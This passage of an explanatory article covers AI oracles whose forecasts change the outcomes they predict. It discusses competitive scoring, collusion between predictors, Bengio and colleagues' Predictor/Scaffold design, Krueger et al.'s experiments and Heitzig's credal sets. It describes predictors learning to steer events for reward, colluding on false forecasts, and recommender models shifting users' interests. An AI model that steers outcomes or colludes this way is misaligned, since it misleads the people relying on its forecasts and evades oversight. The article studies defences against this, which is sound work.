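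The guarantee is weaker for actions not taken, since a moderate lie about them may not lower a predictor's score. The decision-maker could reward honesty about every action by always choosing one on which the predictors disagree, but then even slight random error in the forecasts could lead to an arbitrarily bad choice. A safer option is to randomise only among actions that the decision-maker would be willing to take anyway.

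### When the competition breaks down

*Equal information* matters because the cancellation depends on a well-informed rival. Suppose B has no information and always predicts 50%, and the doctors average the two forecasts. If A is honest, the doctors provide extra care and A's expected reward is (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. If A instead reports a 95% risk with care, the averages are 72.5% with care and 70% without, so the doctors withhold it. A's expected reward is then (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16, so A again gains by steering.

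Using copies of one model would give the predictors similar information. Different models may also be fairly similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. But a predictor has nothing to gain from correcting a mistake it unknowingly shares with its rival.

*Collusion* can't raise the total reward, because the rewards always add up to zero. It even helps in one setting, where three or more predictors report to a decision-maker who averages their forecasts. One honest predictor may be unable to correct a false forecast that all the others give, but Hudson's 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that the guarantee of honesty returns if groups of predictors can change their reports together. Collusion is dangerous when predictors have goals besides reward. If two of them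 always give identical forecasts, both get zero whether the forecasts are true or false, so they lose no reward by agreeing on a false one. The only incentive to be honest is that either could earn more by switching to an accurate forecast while the other doesn't, and copies of one model may not act on it.

The theorem also doesn't cover *influence outside the listed actions*. Hudson describes a diner who asks only which restaurant to choose. A predictor could still affect what the diner orders. For instance, if it forecasts that they won't enjoy the meal, they might order something cheap. Listing more detailed options reduces this influence, and repeatedly halving a long list keeps it manageable, with about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions. But a public warning about a bank reaches thousands of depositors, and no single decision-maker can list and choose all their reactions. The method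 therefore suits private advice better than published forecasts. A predictor that could also act in the world would have a reason to make its own forecast come true and its rival's fail.

### Experiments with trained predictors

Hudson tested the method in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences was more likely to take actions whose predicted outcomes it preferred. To encourage steering, Hudson let the predictor learn from its effect on the decision during training.

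With an ordinary score, the predictor became the most accurate about the actions taken. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. This happened when the rival was a frozen copy giving identical forecasts and when random changes to the network produced two different forecasts.

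A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to steer. Competition between two different forecasts eliminated steering faster and more completely than training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. Training against the frozen copy worked about as well as that simpler training, as the algebra would suggest, because a change of action moves both scores equally, so the predictor learns nothing from it. The main results held under other scoring rules and decision rules, and with more than two predictors.

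The evidence on whether these scoring methods prevent steering still comes from toy settings like this one. Work on language models has mostly focused on improving their forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026) used the Brier score to train agents that look up information before forecasting. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five proper rules as rewards for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b, and most of them improved its forecasts. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, while training on the logarithmic score gave the best logarithmic score and the best calibration.

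The training method in that comparison samples several forecasts for each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, subtracting the average is the same subtraction as in Hudson's rule, so making the event more predictable should earn no extra reward. Testing this would require events that the forecasts can influence.

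*Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) is more closely related to self-fulfilling predictions. Park gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro increasing amounts of information about George Soros's theory that market prices change the economic conditions they are supposed to reflect. The models then forecast markets during past booms and busts, including the dot-com bubble of 1996–2001, so their forecasts could not affect the outcomes.

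## Predicting the answer's effect and fixing in advance which answer is released

A scoring rule grades forecasts against events that those forecasts have influenced, so it has to cancel the reward for steering. Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose instead to train the Predictor on a fixed set of past records, so that it is never graded on events its forecasts have influenced. The Predictor estimates what would follow from each answer it might give. The Scaffold then uses these estimates to choose which answer to release, following rules that people wrote in advance.

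### An answer as an intervention

Suppose someone hears that a trusted oracle has announced a 90% chance of a bank run. They can conclude that depositors will probably panic, and also that the oracle probably had evidence that the bank was weak. Only the panic is an effect of the announcement. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat a released answer as an intervention, written do(·), which means that the model sets the answer from outside and doesn't count it as evidence about its causes. The Predictor has to estimate

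Q(y | x, do(release q)),

the probability that statement y is true in context x if the Scaffold releases the answer q. Changing q can change the Predictor's estimates about the future but not about the past, so announcing 90% never makes the bank's existing accounts look worse.

In the company example, the Predictor would learn that announcing 6 leads to a profit of 7.8 and that announcing 10.5 leads to a profit of 10.5. Both estimates are correct, and the Predictor doesn't have to choose between the announcements. The prior and the fixed records determine a single training target for each q. To train the Predictor to answer such queries, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which a forecast affects an outcome, and adding the results to the training data.

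Two rules keep the effects of answers from influencing the Predictor's training. Training may simulate what a released answer leads to, but no correction may pass back through that answer to the Predictor. The designers also may not reward, adjust or select a Predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of its answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

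### How the Scaffold chooses

The Scaffold looks for an answer that the Predictor would still give after taking its release into account:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

This is the condition f(p) = p, with the Predictor's estimates in place of the true reaction function. In the company example, the only solution is 10.5. In the bank example, the solutions are 0%, 50% and 100%. When there are several solutions, Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, which can include choosing the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If the designers have listed a bank run as a harm, the Scaffold announces 0%. A few months earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested choosing without regard to consequences. The newer rule gives the system a preference about outcomes, but keeps that preference in code that people can read.

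When no answer satisfies the equation, the Scaffold can release the one with the smallest mismatch. In the extreme school example, this rule selects 50%, an answer that makes the pupil drop out. The gap is then 50 percentage points. Announcing 49.9% leaves a gap of 50.1 points, because the pupil gets help and graduates. The designers would therefore also need a rule about harm.

The Scaffold can also release nothing. It asks the Predictor how likely a harmful event H, which the designers have specified, would be if it released q and if it stayed silent. It withholds q if

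log-odds(H | release q) − log-odds(H | release nothing) ≥ α,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)) and α is a limit that the designers set. If a forecast would raise the risk of a bank run from 2% to 10%, the difference is about 1.7, and a limit of 1 would block it. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor may put the chance at 55%, but the Scaffold gives no number if answering would carry a 30% risk of harm.

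The rule depends on silence being the safe option. An oracle that usually answers questions about banks could start a panic by suddenly refusing, and Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where silence carries risk need separate analysis. Limiting the risk from each answer also doesn't limit the total risk, since many small risks can add up to a large one.

### What consequence-invariance rules out

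Even without an explicit reward for consequences, training might favour some outcomes indirectly. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, consequence-invariance. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when futures with equal prior probability are swapped and the past is left unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every Predictor and its swapped counterpart the same.

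Their example is a counter on a number line that moves one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the announced probability, except that it never goes below 25% or above 75%. Any forecast from 25% to 75% is therefore correct once announced, so an oracle could choose among these forecasts to steer the counter. To bring it to +10, the oracle could announce 75% whenever the counter is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right, and checks of its accuracy would find no errors.

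The prior treats left and right the same, so swapping them must leave a consequence-invariant Predictor unchanged. The probabilities it gives for a step to the right at +5 and at −5 must therefore add up to 100%. The steering oracle announces 75% at both positions, a total of 150%, so it fails the test.

An oracle that steers the counter towards 0 passes the symmetry check, because the 25% it announces at +5 and the 75% it announces at −5 add up to 100%. An oracle also passes if it drives the counter to +10 from the right half of the line and to −10 from the left half. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry doesn't protect against a target at 0. Moving the counter around a circle from a random starting position drawn after release fixes this, because no position is then special.

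Real questions rarely have such symmetry, and a bank's failure and survival, for example, do not. Bengio and colleagues note that a valid swap has to preserve the logic of the entire world, which usually rules out simply exchanging an event for its opposite. The protection is stronger when more swaps are available, but Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many a Predictor's queries could express.

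### Selecting models by their results

The ban on selecting Predictors by their results is meant to avoid giving them credit for the later effects of their predictions. Ordinary training corrects one prediction at a time and gives no such credit, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how easily it can return.

In one test, a model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best prediction for each was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly 0 at the next step and therefore easy to predict. Models trained in the ordinary way almost never learned this trick, because the extra error came immediately and the benefit a step later. The researchers then trained many models side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth.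 They didn't change how they measured error, but with large populations the models often learned to predict more than 0.5.

Selection had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender. Models trained with selection, in groups of 20, became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further than models trained without it. The extra influence appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker models couldn't learn to exert it. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating models through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each model's influence went to another model. This nearly stopped models from exploiting their influence in most of the simple tests but didn't work well in the recommender.

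A company would create the same pressure if it released several versions of an oracle and kept the one with the best record. In the bank example, a version that caused runs by announcing 100% would beat one that correctly announced 50%. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to select this way. Customers would do the same if they switched to the oracle with the best record, and training requirements don't apply to them.

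### What the safety theorem assumes

Bengio and colleagues also limit the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of H too far even with the Scaffold's check in place:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For a chatbot to seriously harm the mental health of 100 users, for example, the Predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

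The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, and a single hidden disposition could produce all 10,000 together. LawZero expects C to be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm, but nobody can compute either number directly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

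The theorem offers little protection against the simplest self-fulfilling forecasts. It covers harms that require many wrong answers or very large errors, but one slightly exaggerated announcement might ruin a bank. In that case, protection depends on the Scaffold's check, which is only as good as the Predictor's estimate of how depositors will react.

Engineers can search the training code for signals that reward consequences, but finding none may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues argue that a consequence-invariant objective can't contain such a reward, at least in a standard class of cases, but they haven't shown that training without an explicit reward is consequence-invariant. They suggest a construction that would stop errors in forecasts of the future from changing beliefs about the past, but they haven't established that this would guarantee consequence invariance either. The guarantee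 also covers only a single Predictor.

### When earlier answers shape later training data

A fixed set of records goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues allow a later training run to include events that earlier answers influenced, if they enter as ordinary records. The loop could then return if the new Predictor is wrong about what caused those events, or if training rewards it for steering events.

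A record of every release helps show how much forecasts affect outcomes. Suppose a company's forecasts over three rounds of training were 6, 7.8 and 8.88. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two successive retrainings are enough to measure how much forecasts influence profit in a linear model like this one. The forecast rose by 1.8 and then by 1.08, so each extra unit of forecast adds 1.08/1.8 = 0.6 to profit. The part of profit that doesn't depend on the forecast is 7.8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.2, so the self-consistent forecast is 4.2/(1 − 0.6) = 10.5. The method fails if the underlying business or investors' trust changes between rounds.

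Retraining can make forecasts converge on a wrong value. Hardt proves that penalising large forecasts makes retraining converge even when the forecasts strongly influence the outcome. For example, if raising a profit forecast by 1 raised the actual profit by 1.2, a suitable penalty would make the forecasts converge on 7, but announcing 7 would lead to a profit of 12.6.

The records can also come from people who respond to predictions differently from the wider population. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider an app whose predictions affect both its existing and potential users. In the worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on its own data but predicts the wider population badly.

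Another difficulty is that the Scaffold doesn't choose answers at random. If it always announces the same forecast in the same circumstances, the records contain no evidence of how people would have reacted to a different one. Varying or withholding some answers at random would provide that evidence, but it would sometimes mean releasing a worse answer.

A further experiment by Krueger and colleagues suggests that good records would help prevent steering. A learner played repeatedly against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point in the current round and earned it a full point in the next. Its training counted only the current round, so it should have learned never to cooperate. Yet in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, without any selection among models. The learner had no access to its previous move. Because it usually repeated that move, cooperating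 tended to coincide with the reward for having cooperated before. A record of the previous move would have made it clear that defecting earns half a point more, whatever that move had been.

Recording releases as interventions gives a new Predictor similar information, so it can attribute last year's bank run to last year's warning. But the records don't prevent selection from one generation of Predictors to the next. If developers keep the training method whose last Predictor had the best track record after release, they repeat, more slowly, the selection that Krueger and colleagues studied. The ban on selecting by consequences would have to cover the choice of training method too.

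### Reporting a set of answers

When several answers are self-consistent, the Scaffold must choose one. Heitzig thinks a capable system could learn to use any such choice to influence the outcome, and proposes that the oracle report a credal set (a set of probabilities) instead of a single number. As with the Predictor and the Scaffold, a trained network would only estimate people's reactions, and ordinary code would compute the set.

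Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C. One could require only that f(C) belong to C, but the full range from 0% to 100% always meets that requirement. If 10% and 90% are both self-consistent, the sets {10%} and {90%} also meet it, and somebody would have to choose between them. People may also act on only part of an answer, such as its most optimistic value. Heitzig therefore requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from people adopting some part of it. Define

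F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where C′ stands for every subset of C, including the empty set, which represents giving no information. The requirement is then F(C) = C.

Adding values to C only adds subsets, so F(C) never shrinks. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a rule with this property has a least fixed point, a solution contained in every other solution, and the oracle reports that set. The theorem doesn't require continuity, so the extreme school example has an answer too. The pupil drops out if there is no forecast and graduates after a forecast of 0%, so the smallest set is {0%, 100%}.

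In Heitzig's start-up example, an oracle that announces a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success makes that figure correct. If the oracle gives no information, the chance is 40%. Announcing a range unsettles people and moves the chance towards 40%.

The smallest set can be built by starting with no forecasts. Announcing nothing leads to 40%, so the set must include 40%. Announcing 40% leads to 31%, so it must also include 31%. Announcing 31% leads to 23%, and announcing both 31% and 40% leads to 27%. Repeating this process fills the range from 10% to about 26% and adds scattered points up to 40%. The set never reaches 80% or 90%, because forecasts that start below 80% drift down towards 10%. Heitzig also describes an even-handed variant that starts with the baseline and all the self-consistent values. In this example, it gives the whole range from 10% to 90%.

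A patchy set is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers oracles that may report only intervals. Let g(p) be the probability that follows when the oracle announces the single value p. If two conditions hold, the smallest interval has a simple form:

- g is continuous, and a higher forecast never leads to a lower probability.
- Announcing a set never leads to a probability outside the range that its individual values would produce.

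The interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent value that people would reach by announcing the baseline and then repeatedly announcing the result. If investors respond to ranges in this way, the company's forecast would be a profit between 6 and 10.5. The start-up example can violate the condition on sets, but its smallest interval is still 10% to 40%.

### The costs of a set

A set can be too wide to help anyone decide. The school counsellor already knows that the pupil will either graduate or drop out, and an oracle restricted to intervals would have to answer "0% to 100%". In the start-up example, the even-handed answer spans 80 percentage points, and announcing it leaves the chance of success at about 41%. Heitzig proves that the smallest set covers the full range only when no narrower set meets the requirement, so a useless answer reflects how unsettled the question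 is.

The smallest set also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose depositors respond to ranges as the interval theorem requires. In the bank example, the interval is 0% to 49% if the chance of a run without a forecast is 49%, but 51% to 100% if that chance is 51%. The even-handed variant avoids this jump by always reporting 0% to 100%. Heitzig leaves open which variant is better, so the designers still have to choose one before anyone asks a question.

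The most serious difficulty is estimating f. An oracle that answers with a set of whole percentages from 0 to 100 has more than 10^30 possible sets to choose from. Even if people respond only to the lowest and highest values in the set, about 5,000 cases remain. An outcome can be observed only for the set that the oracle releases, and Heitzig lists how to estimate the reactions to the other sets as an open question.

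Errors in these unchecked estimates could again allow the oracle to steer the outcome, much as the intensive care predictor could give a false forecast for a treatment that nobody then gave. If the true baseline for the bank is 49% and the network estimates 51%, the oracle announces 51% to 100% and makes a run more likely, and no outcome exposes the false baseline. Keeping the oracle silent on randomly chosen occasions would test the baseline, but not the predicted reactions to the thousands of other sets.
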